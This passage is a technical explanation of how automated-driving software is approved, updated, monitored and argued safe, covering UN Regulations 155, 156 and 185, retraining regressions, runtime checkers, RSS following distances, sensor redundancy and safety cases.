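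The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and the authority tests a sample vehicle. For updates sent wirelessly, the manufacturer must tell the user what will change and how long installation will take. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the car must not be drivable during installation.

Inspectors also need to know which software a car contains. The regulation provides an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN Regulation. R152SWIN, for example, represents all the software that matters for approval under Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking. The manufacturer keeps a list of the exact software versions covered by each identifier. It needs to change the identifier only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same identifier may therefore run differently trained networks, and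 an inspector would need the manufacturer's list to tell them apart.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update affects an approval. Under the UNECE text, it must consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether earlier test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It must also record whether it asked for approval and confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.

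These questions are easy to answer for a new music player or a feature that lets the car steer itself for the first time. They are harder to answer for a retrained pedestrian detector. It performs the same function, its documents may need no change, and it will probably still brake for the dummy used in the approval test. But retraining may have changed every weight, so on a strict reading the old test results apply to a different network. On a looser reading, they remain valid as long as the manufacturer expects the same test result, even if the detector now behaves differently in cases the test never included, such as a pedestrian under an umbrella.

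This leaves authorities dependent on the manufacturer's judgement. *Cyber security & trust crucial for automated driving* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes wireless updates as a black-box process for vehicle authorities and a car as "practically a new vehicle again after every update". The second description is exaggerated for a minor update, such as a new music player, but fits a new end-to-end model quite well.

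In 2026, UN groups have been trying to close some of the gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* lists a February plan to number approval extensions so that they account for updates. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a working party discussed adding rules on software identification and updates to all the relevant regulations it oversees.

### What retraining can break

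A network uses the same weights for many situations, and training changes them to reduce the average error. If many of the new clips show umbrellas, a change that helps with umbrellas may make the network worse at recognising cyclists in rain capes while barely affecting the average error. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an ability almost entirely because the new training data no longer includes examples that require it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada asked the UN's working group on AI to describe this risk in its reference document. Developers reduce the risk by mixing old examples into the new training data, so they must keep those recordings.

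Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one in 80. The new version fails 20% less often, but it may have fixed 50 of the old failures and introduced 30 others in situations that the fleet used to handle well. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call these new errors "negative flips" and reduce them by training the new model to agree with the old one, especially on examples that the old one got right. Too much agreement would also preserve the old model's mistakes.

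Engineers therefore compare versions encounter by encounter and look at each new failure. They also need fresh tests, because a team that uses the same 10,000 encounters to accept or reject every release will gradually select versions that happen to do well on them. ITF recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their own test scenarios for the same reason.

The comparison can also show how much of the old mileage still counts. Let d be the share of encounters in which the new version would drive noticeably differently, and q its failure rate in those encounters. Then

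p(new) ≤ p(old) + dq

Suppose the old version has handled 30,000 encounters without a failure, which puts its failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Engineers run the recordings through both versions and find different plans in 1% of them, or 300 encounters. They simulate these in closed loop, and the new version passes them all. By the rule of three, q is below 1%, so dq is below one in 10,000. The limit for the new version is then two in 10,000, twice the old limit, and the engineers reach it without driving another 300 million kilometres.

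The saving shrinks as the versions diverge. If retraining an end-to-end model changed the plan in 30% of encounters, engineers would have to simulate 9,000 encounters to reach the same limit. The allowances also add up, so after ten releases that each added one in 10,000, the original mileage would support a limit of only 11 in 10,000 unless the newer versions had gathered evidence of their own. The method also assumes that the simulator is accurate, that the recordings resemble future driving, and that "noticeably differently" includes a braking delay of a few tenths of a second.

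Releasing the update to a few cars first catches only large mistakes. If 1% of a million-car fleet receives it, and each car drives 400 hours a year at an average of 30 km/h, those cars will meet about 230 pedestrians stepping out in the first week. A week without failures would show only that the new version fails in fewer than 1.3% of such encounters. A failure rate of one in 1,000, five times the new version's limit of two in 10,000, could easily produce no failures that week.

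### A recall without a workshop

The United States has no approval procedure like the UN's. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can send updates without prior approval, but they must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. If the defect is in software, the remedy may be another update, which can be installed without taking the car to a workshop.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. Waymo had already installed new software across the fleet by 17 November.

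The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further illegal passes after Waymo had told it the software was fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. Nobody had reported an injury from these incidents at that point. The episode shows why a company needs evidence that a fix works beyond the recorded cases. A stopped bus can stand at a junction, across a driveway or half hidden behind a lorry, and a model that has learned to wait in one of these places may still drive on in another.

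Fixing cars wirelessly is better than sending letters that ask owners to visit a workshop, because some owners never go. But wireless fixes also make it cheaper to release software before it is ready, and only thorough testing or the prospect of penalties offsets the temptation to do so.

### When a security patch can't wait

Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets an attacker reach the brakes through the car's wireless connection. The manufacturer writes a patch in two days, but its full safety tests take six weeks. The fleet stays exposed during the tests, and publishing the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. If the manufacturer skips the tests, the patch might delay brake messages in every car at once.

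UN rules set no fixed time limit for dealing with vulnerabilities. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to deal with them within a "reasonable timeframe", while Regulation 156 requires it to confirm that each update has passed verification and validation. The UK's approval authority considers ISO's *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* the standard closest to Regulation 156. It sets out processes for planning updates but does not prescribe a particular technology.

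Good design reduces the conflict. If the wireless software runs separately from the driving software and is proven not to interfere with it, engineers can patch the wireless software and test mainly that part and its interfaces. They can also switch off the vulnerable connection while they prepare the patch, since a car that loses remote door-unlocking for six weeks is still safe to drive. A robotaxi operator can take the harsher step of keeping its cars in the depot.

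None of this helps much if the flaw is in the driving model. When a printed pattern stops a network from detecting pedestrians, the remedy is often to retrain the network, and the manufacturer then has to check again what else has changed. The manufacturer might restrict the feature to lower speeds until it has tested the new model.

Safety and security requirements also conflict over how to undo a bad update. Safety engineers want to be able to restore the last version that worked, but security engineers want the car to refuse old versions because an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. A manufacturer can satisfy both by combining the old driving model with the patched security software and signing the result as a new release. The manufacturer needs to prepare and test this combination before anything goes wrong.

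### The Dutch proposal

On 22 October 2026 the Netherlands presented the UN's working group on AI with a proposal that would change how authorities deal with retrained models. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the scope as the data lifecycle, model development, verification and validation, change control and monitoring in operation. The requirements would apply to the organisation's processes, in line with existing standards such as ISO 26262. Authorities would not need test procedures for each AI product, and updated models would not need re-approval.

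There are good practical reasons for this. An authority that took three months to approve each model could not keep up with a manufacturer that releases one every month, and the delay would hold back improvements that prevent crashes. A short approval test also reveals little about rare failures. Inspectors might learn more by examining how the manufacturer checks for regressions and whether anyone there has the power to stop a release.

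The main objection, as with the functional safety standards, is that a sound process can still produce a bad model. Re-approval at least requires someone outside the company to examine the version that will be used on public roads.

In April the United Kingdom proposed a list of organisational risks for the group's reference document, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. The list includes safety processes that degrade over time, ineffective management of changes and too little independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it. A management system is supposed to prevent these problems, but an auditor who visits occasionally may not notice if it stops doing so.

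Germany and Japan had taken a different approach in May, proposing requirements for data sets along with defined test criteria and thresholds. An authority could check the model itself against such thresholds. They are difficult to choose for every kind of system, but without any, two manufacturers with equally good paperwork could release models of very different quality.

The proposal also adds to the growing number of certificates. In September, industry associations objected to a separate plan, arguing that it would lead to double or triple approvals of the same management systems. Several governments have also opposed automatically recognizing one another's management-system certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Their opposition matters more if a certificate replaces the re-approval of each model, because a country would then rely on a foreign audit for every later version.

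A compromise would let manufacturers update their models freely within limits agreed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the planned changes and the tests they must pass, and needs no new application for changes that stay within the plan. For a car, the plan might allow retraining on new data if the model performs no worse on a hidden set of pedestrian encounters held by the authority. A new sensor, a higher top speed or a different kind of model would still need approval. This would keep most of the update speed that the Netherlands wants, while still requiring updates to pass a test that the manufacturer doesn't control.

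GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group is preparing a reference document for June 2027. That document will not itself change the law. Binding changes for automated driving systems would more likely come through amendments to Regulation 185. The topics for its second phase include system updates, thresholds and end-to-end AI, and the drafts are due by January 2029.

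## Monitors, redundancy and fallback around a learned driver

A flawed update does less harm if the car's safety doesn't depend on the learned driving model alone. Many developers therefore pair the model with a simpler, conventional program called a checker. The model proposes a trajectory, and the checker tests whether it would keep the car clear of everything around it. If it wouldn't, the car switches to a fallback, which may be a second planner or a command to brake. The checker is a type of runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during driving and can trigger a safe response.

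This division works because judging a plan is easier than making one. A planner has to compute how to pass a school bus, but a checker needs only the positions and speeds of surrounding objects and the car's braking ability. Engineers can specify the checker, test every branch of it and develop it to a high ASIL, which they cannot do for a large network. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) lists determinism, transparency and the absence of any single point of failure among its design principles for the supervising channel.

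Suppose the learned planner in the car at 50 km/h misses the pedestrian and proposes to drive straight on. A checker with its own lidar data detects a solid object 20 metres ahead, calculates that the car needs 12 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on, and commands braking. The checker doesn't need to recognise the object as a person, so an umbrella makes little difference.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several such designs and finds that a simple checker reacts to false alarms, has a fallback that can do little, and cannot detect a danger missing from its own model of the surroundings. Combining the checker's model with the planner's reduces false alarms, but the two are then no longer fully separate and may contain the same mistakes.

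False alarms matter because dangerous plans are rare. If the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours and the checker raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, about 99% of overrides are unnecessary, and each of those could cause a rear-end collision.

### From detection to standstill

The car in the example has about 570 milliseconds (ms) to apply its brakes fully. A checker with a lidar that scans 20 times a second might use that time as follows, again with round numbers for illustration.

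| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next scan | up to 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Detect an object in the car's path | 60 ms | 0.8 m |
| Confirm it in a second scan | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Compare it with the planned trajectory and decide | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| Switch to the fallback and send the brake command | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 200 ms | 2.8 m |

The total is 390 ms, so the checker has 180 ms to spare. Its decision is ready after 170 ms, but it can wait until 350 ms before overriding the planner. A planner that keeps to the earlier time budget delivers its own plan just before then. Waiting avoids an emergency intervention whenever the planner brakes by itself, but it leaves no margin if anything else is slow. The checker also needs a timer so that it treats a missing trajectory as a fault instead of waiting for a stalled model.

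After the brakes are fully on, the car takes another 1.7 seconds to stop. The stable state a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue safely is usually called a minimal risk condition, or a mitigated risk condition in some newer texts. In a city, standing still in the lane may be acceptable. On a motorway, stopping in a lane is dangerous, and getting out of the lane takes much longer. Braking gently to a stop from 130 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 18 seconds and 326 metres. The fallback has to steer the whole way, so it needs working sensors, steering, brakes and electrical power after the main system has failed.

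The required response to a failure depends on the level of automation. NVIDIA says in its safety report that a Level 2 system must detect the failure and return control to the driver, while Level 3 and 4 systems must continue to operate safely until they reach a stable state. Depending on the fault, the car might stop, switch to a backup, or slow down and leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

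*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an immediate switch to a verified fallback module when a detection function reports a fault in the primary module. But the fallback starts from wherever the primary module has left the car, which may be halfway through a turn or too close to a lorry to stop. A checker therefore has to reject a plan while the fallback still has a safe manoeuvre available.

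The cause of a failure may also affect the fallback. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 car, gives the example of a system that brakes to a stop when steering control fails. If an icy road caused the steering failure, the brakes won't work well either.

### A formula for following distance

A checker needs a definition of "too close". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and self-driving technology, and wanted to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from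 hitting it.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ that of the car in front. The response time ρ runs from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until the following car brakes. The formula assumes the worst during that time, namely that the following car accelerates at its maximum permitted rate a. It then brakes at no less than b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance covered during the response time, the third is the following car's braking distance and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

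Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the gap must be

6.9 + 0.3 + 18.5 − 12.1 = 13.6 metres

With a response time of 1.5 seconds, which a large reasoning model could easily need, it must be

20.8 + 2.3 + 23.8 − 12.1 = 34.8 metres

The extra second adds 21 metres to the gap, more than the 14 metres the car travels in a second at 50 km/h, because the formula includes the speed the car could gain before it responds. If the software prevented acceleration during that time, the longer gap would shrink from 34.8 to 24.9 metres. At 50 km/h, a car takes 2.5 seconds to cover 34.8 metres, and in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long.

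Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows the rule never hits the car in front, provided the car in front brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along a lane with a computer-checked proof and turned the model into code that engineers can test in simulation. The rule is also quick to compute, because the car applies it to each of the other vehicles separately and obeys the strictest result, so 50 vehicles need 50 short calculations.

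The proof doesn't determine the values of a, b and B. If B were infinite, the car would have to assume that every vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and traffic would barely flow. If B is too low, a hard stop by the car in front can cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. With v₂ = 0, the formula also gives the gap to a stationary obstacle, and the values above require 25.7 metres at 50 km/h. A pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead is then too close, and the car should have passed the parked vehicles at no more than about 42 km/h. If the car may assume braking at 8 metres per second squared and no acceleration, 19 metres are enough, so whether 50 km/h counts as safe on this street depends on these two parameters.

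A more basic limit is that RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If no sensor detects a pedestrian, the formula has no value for v₂, and the car can hit them while following every rule. Mobileye therefore aims for no crashes from bad driving decisions, which it considers achievable through RSS, but measures how often perception fails.

### Splitting a safety requirement

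ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict requirement between redundant elements. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM (ordinary engineering practice). Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. The last split suits a learned planner best. The planner could be rated QM if the checker met ASIL D and could prevent every dangerous action.

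When a driver supervises the car, a simple limiter can often meet the strictest safety requirement so that the learned software doesn't have to. In the BMW framework's example of a lane-keeping system, the driver could not control a sudden, violent turn of the wheel, so a limiter developed to ASIL D, which needs no camera, restricts how hard the system can steer. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the software that finds the lane can be QM, and engineers might accept one failure in 1,000 hours, a rate they can confirm on the road.

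A driverless car has nobody to correct the remaining errors, so the monitor has to perceive the road too. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, suggest pairing an AI component that serves an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to a lower level, such as ASIL B. But if ASIL D is split into two ASIL B parts, the AI component must also reach ASIL B, which is the difficulty the split was supposed to remove.

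BMW's engineers kept the original grade for every perception channel, although a fault in one could not by itself affect the car's reaction. They concluded that they could not lower the grades because each channel sometimes misses an object even when nothing has broken, so none meets the original requirement by itself. Their reading of the standard is strict but sound, and it means that redundant sensors can make a car much safer without reducing the paperwork for any of them.

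### Why two channels are rarely independent

If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 10⁴, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10⁸ encounters. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. With p as the failure rate of one channel and β as the shared fraction,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

The first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second about 10⁻⁸, so the pair fails about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel that is vulnerable to the same cause barely helps, because the first term stays the same. Making each channel fail a tenth as often reduces joint failures by a factor of ten, whereas with independent channels it would reduce them by a factor of a hundred.

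Redundancy still greatly reduces the evidence that engineers need, if they can justify assuming that the sensors fail independently. The BMW framework considers a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Cautious estimates of their failure rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which give a chance of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that at least two fail together. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops.

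The thousand encounters provide little evidence about shared causes of sensor failure, however. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 is undetectable to two of the sensors. The system would then fail about 45 times as often as estimated, but there is a 61% chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such pedestrian. The framework includes a realistic example of this problem, in which both radar and lidar software struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. BMW's engineers therefore measure how the sensors fail in each type of scenario and model the dependence between them.

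Measuring β directly takes a lot of testing. To show by the rule of three that β is below 1%, engineers would need to collect 300 failures of one channel and find that the other channel failed in none of those cases. If the first channel fails once in 10⁴ encounters, that takes three million encounters, the same number needed to show a joint failure rate below one in a million by testing the pair.

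Shared training data is an easily overlooked common cause of failure in redundant channels. A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, but developers usually train the networks for both on recordings from the same drives. If those drives included no wheelchair users, both networks may fail to recognise one, even if the lidar measures the wheelchair accurately. Labels can cause the same problem, because if a single model labels both the camera images and the lidar scans, both networks learn its mistakes. An update can also introduce an error into two channels at the same time.

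The BMW framework specifies independent data sets, collected on the road, for its three sensor channels, and an analysis of the training and evaluation tools for errors. Independent data sets prevent direct copying between channels, but they can still share gaps. Two data sets recorded in the same country in the same summer would both lack snow, for example. A checker that reacts to any solid object in the car's path avoids some of these shared gaps because it doesn't need to identify the object.

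In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose building redundancy into a single large model. Each sensor has its own encoder, which converts the sensor's data into a common numerical form that the rest of the network can use even if one sensor fails. The proposal is a concept without test results, and the researchers leave it to future work to verify that the encoders are independent. Their suggested implementation projects the lidar data onto the camera image and sends both through the same network. That could help when a camera fails, but an error in the shared network affects all later processing.

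### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Another kind of monitor checks for signs that the model is unreliable at a given moment. It might compare a camera image with the training data, usually after a network has reduced both to short lists of numbers, and raise an alarm if the image is far from anything in that data. This can trigger alarms on unfamiliar images that the model handles correctly and miss errors on familiar ones. For example, a model may correctly detect a carnival float that was absent from its training data but miss an ordinary pedestrian in a dark coat. Such a monitor can also reject correct detections, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did.

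AI models can also monitor one another. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several models each list objects with their classes, positions and orientations, so the car can continue if one model fails. If the whole group becomes unreliable, the car can use a separate path without AI. Running several models requires more computation, and they are still likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data.

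Checking whether the output makes sense over time is much cheaper. Yang and Wang's Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) does this with rules in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for how measurements should change. One of their examples is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The rule requires that whenever an object classed as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence exceeds 0.8 at some point within 0.1 seconds. A tool converts such rules into a small program that reads the network's outputs while the car drives.

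Yang and Wang tested FAME in a simulator with YOLOv4, a common object detector. Their rule required the detector to find a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. It used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector and less than one megabyte of memory.

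In one of the failures the monitor caught, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking could not have vanished. In the two failures it missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

The cost figures are convincing, but the detection rate is less so. With only 31 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The paper also defines a failure as a violation of much the same rule that the monitor checks, so a high detection rate was likely. No false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6% per run. If each run lasted 30 seconds, that would allow one false alarm every 14 minutes.

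The method is also least useful for the pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, because the monitor can detect that a tracked person has disappeared, but not that the detector has never found someone. To catch pedestrians misclassified as statues, Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that a true pedestrian must never have the class "statue". This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true class is known, but a car on the road would need another sensor to provide that information. Rules that tolerate brief errors also raise the alarm later. FAME is therefore a lightweight addition to a second perception channel, not a replacement for one. Its alarms would also be good triggers for saving recordings, since each one marks a moment when the model behaved inconsistently.

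### What manufacturers have built

*NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) describes a learned end-to-end model that runs in parallel with a rule-based "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The learned model does the core driving, while the classical stack provides redundancy and acts as a guardrail. According to TechDefused, an evaluator decides which is active at any moment. NVIDIA also offers an operating system that isolates safety-critical functions so that a failure elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle's controls.

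The best argument for this design is that the learned model can handle situations that no programmer anticipated, while engineers can specify and test the rules that limit it. As evidence, Kani cites the CLA's result as the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP's safety ratings, in a year when the organisation tested 49 models. But those ratings also cover how well a car protects people in a crash, and they assess standard features such as emergency braking, not an end-to-end model driving across a city. Similarly, independent assessors certified NVIDIA's operating system to ASIL D, but that certification does not measure how often the learned planner is wrong.

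The human driver is still an important part of the design, because an attentive person may catch a fault that gets past both sets of software. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes a driver assistance system with ten cameras, five radar sensors, 12 ultrasonic sensors and no lidar. The new S-Class is supposed to support driverless operation later, and Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* lists redundant computers and lidar as additions for that purpose.

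Mobileye separates the channels by sensor. One subsystem uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each has to detect everything and build a complete model of the surroundings. *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the common practice of letting each sensor contribute part of one shared model. Mobileye argues that with two complete models, the probability of missing an object is the product of two small probabilities, and that it can validate each subsystem against a much easier target.

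The 2017 RSS paper aims for no more than one fatality in 10⁹ hours and claims that about 10⁵ hours of driving data are enough to validate the sensing. By the rule of three, 10⁵ hours without a failure put the failure rate of each of two subsystems below 3 in 10⁵ hours. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is below 9 in 10¹⁰. If 1% of failures are shared, however, the limit rises to about 3 in 10⁷, or 300 times the target. Mobileye's case therefore depends on how independent the subsystems are, and its published explanation of the method gives no measured rate of joint failures. Separate sensors are still a good reason to expect a low rate, and they also make the car harder to deceive with a laser or a printed pattern.

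Two channels can't settle a disagreement, so Mobileye adds a third role. A "primary" system plans, a "guardian" checks the plan, and a "fallback" takes over if the guardian rejects it. For a simple decision about braking, this is the same as a majority vote among three sensors. If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a false one in 0.1% of scenes, with independent errors, a majority misses only 0.03% of pedestrians and brakes without cause in 0.0003% of scenes. Braking whenever any sensor detects someone would miss even fewer pedestrians but would triple the unnecessary braking of a single sensor, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. The guardian design extends the idea to whole trajectories, where a vote doesn't work because three planners may propose three different but equally safe paths.

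BMW has put a similar design into production for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A planner designed for a comfortable ride uses the combined data from all sensors. The car switches to a safe fallback trajectory if checks based on at least two of the separate sensor channels find a violation. This car went through regulatory approval, so the design is practical, at least within a narrow operational design domain (ODD).

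Tesla and Wayve rely mainly on a single end-to-end model. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* contrasts Mobileye's parallel sensing systems with Tesla's approach, which relies primarily on cameras and AI. Elon Musk has argued that extra sensors reduce safety because the software has to choose between them when they conflict. A majority vote largely solves this problem, but it requires three good channels, which add to the cost and computing load of every car.

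A better argument for the end-to-end approach is that a checker has to be simpler than the planner, so it will sometimes reject a correct plan. If a burning vehicle blocks the lane, the safest course may be to cross a solid line, which a checker that enforces traffic rules would prevent. Each new rule also needs an exception, and the rules and exceptions together can become as hard to verify as the model. This is a strong argument against checking driving style or compliance with traffic law, but it is a weak reason to omit a check for imminent collisions.

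The scaling studies by NVIDIA and Waymo support the claim that learned driving improves with data, but they do not show that it improves enough to make a checker unnecessary. Tesla's published crash rates for its supervised system are well below the US average, but they measure the system and an attentive driver together. Mercedes-Benz, a cautious customer, has chosen Wayve's software for driver assistance in a new model, where a human also supervises.

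Waymo has the best safety record without a human driver. It combines learned models with several types of sensor and a separate layer that checks every trajectory. Its record is some evidence for independent checking, but Waymo also uses detailed maps and drives only in selected cities, so we can't tell from its crash rate how much the checking contributes. Manufacturers could give better evidence by publishing how often their checkers override the planner, and how many of those cases end in a collision when engineers replay them in simulation without the override.

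## Safety cases and the vehicle rules that require them

Before a car with a learned driving model and a checker may carry passengers, someone has to decide whether the combination is safe enough. A safety case combines partial evidence from mileage, simulations and audits into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A manufacturer might claim that its car brakes for pedestrians at night and offer 3,000 night encounters without a failure as evidence. In the argument, the manufacturer has to explain why these encounters resemble the ones the car will have on the road. Without this explanation, an assessor couldn't tell whether all 3,000 took place on the same well-lit street.

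### A safety case for one pedestrian

Engineers usually arrange a safety case as a tree, with a broad claim at the top and narrower claims beneath it. For the car at 50 km/h, the top claim might be that when pedestrians step out, it fails to brake in at most one of 10,000 encounters, or 100 in a million. The engineers could divide those 100 failures among the narrower claims, allowing 70 for pedestrians the software misses, 20 for late answers and 10 for hardware faults.

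| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses at most 70 pedestrians in a million encounters | Simulated and staged encounters, with results for each group of pedestrians | The tests resemble the streets where the car drives |
| Its answer is late in at most 20 | Running times on the car's own chip | No other program slows the driving model |
| A hardware fault prevents braking in at most 10 | Failure rates of components, fault injection | The backup keeps its power supply |
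| No feasible attack hides the pedestrian, delays the answer or cancels the braking | Threat analysis, attempted break-ins | Attacks that looked very difficult remain so |
| The car runs the version that the engineers tested | Checksums and update records | Changes elsewhere in the car don't affect it |

The claim about attacks has no number, so the engineers have to argue separately that they have closed every feasible route.

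Suppose the driving model typically took 150 ms in the tests and never exceeded the 250 ms allowed by the earlier time budget. Six months after launch, the manufacturer adds a voice assistant that shares the graphics processor. The driving model now typically takes 230 ms, and its slowest runs take 350 ms. Its test results look as valid as before because nobody has changed the model.

In the worst case, a run that takes 350 ms makes the car brake about 90 ms too late and hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. The claim about missed pedestrians also fails, because it depends on the number of images. In the earlier example, the system had three images and an independent 1% chance of missing the pedestrian in each, which gave one failure in a million encounters. An extra 100 ms of computing leaves time for only two images, so the rate rises to one in 10,000, which uses up the limit for the whole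 car.

The checker still works, but whenever the planner is late, the checker has to brake without it. If the checker misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car also misses one in 1,000 in those encounters. The engineers had relied on the car missing a pedestrian only if both the planner and the checker failed.

The update also weakens the security claim. In the TrackFlood tests, barely visible changes to the image slowed a detector and its tracker by 9% to 47%. Before the update, a 47% slowdown would have stretched a typical run from 150 to 221 ms, which is still in time. After the update, a 9% slowdown stretches it from 230 to 251 ms, so an attack that was harmless before can now make the car respond too late.

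Engineers can prevent this by recording the timing assumption once and linking it to every claim that relies on it. The people who add the voice assistant then know which claims to check. If different departments document safety, security and computing performance separately, the connection is easy to miss.

### AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

Several published frameworks help manufacturers build such a case. AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, covers only the branch of the tree that concerns a trained model. Its six stages are defining the model's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage provides a template for an argument, which the team completes with its own evidence, as SMIRK's developers did. The deployment stage requires evidence that the model still meets its requirements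 inside the complete system, and this evidence should address the shared graphics processor.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision, including its maintenance. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the safety case must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology, but it requires an independent assessment.

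UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim remains true after the car goes on sale. Late runs make a good indicator. A thousand cars that each run their model five times a second produce 18 million runs an hour. If one run in 100,000 were late, the cars would record 180 late runs an hour, and the manufacturer could detect the voice assistant's effect on the first day. Missed pedestrians are much harder to count, because a car that fails to detect someone may record nothing unusual.

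ISO/TS 5083 (2025) describes how to design, verify and validate an automated driving system at Level 3 or 4. It combines functional safety, safety of the intended functionality and cybersecurity in one process for the whole vehicle. A manufacturer could use it to plan the engineering work that produces evidence for a safety case, and then use UL 4600 to look for gaps in that case. Both are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

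### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules that make a safety case a condition of approval. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice because two international agreements govern vehicle rules. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 has the same technical content but falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition.

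The rules cover Level 3 systems and above, but not driver assistance. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, the central requirement is that a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To do this, the manufacturer must meet five main requirements.

The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers the automated driving system's whole life. An authority or assessor audits this management system. The manufacturer must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible. It must also submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. After launch, it must monitor the fleet and report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls "critical and significant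 occurrences". Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data about its automated driving.

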